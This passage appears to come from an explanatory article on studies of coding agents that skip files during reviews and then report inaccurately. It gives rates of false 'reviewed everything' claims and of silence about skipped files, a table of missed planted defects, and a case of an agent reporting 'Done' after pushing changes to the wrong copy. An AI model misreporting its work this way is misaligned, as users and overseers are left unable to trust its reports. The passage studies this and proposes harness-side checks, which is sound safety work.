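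In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to open more files, but when reviews were still incomplete, the reports were no more honest.

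The researchers had also planted defects in the files:

| Files opened and final report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false reports, so false reports may be less common in ordinary use.

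They didn't ask for confidence ratings, and an agent that falsely claimed a full review might still have given a low one. But a separate rater that sees only the final report can't check which files the agent opened. The harness runs the tools and records every call, so it can compare that record with the list of files and send the agent back to the ones it missed, without asking any model for a confidence rating.

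Checking that the agent did the work doesn't establish that the work achieved its purpose. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 false claims, 69.3% of those it found, as overstating the success of the task. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its work to the wrong copy of the project, so the changes never reached the request the user wanted updated. The tests and the record of tool calls would both look fine, and the harness could catch the mistake only by checking whether the changes had reached that request.
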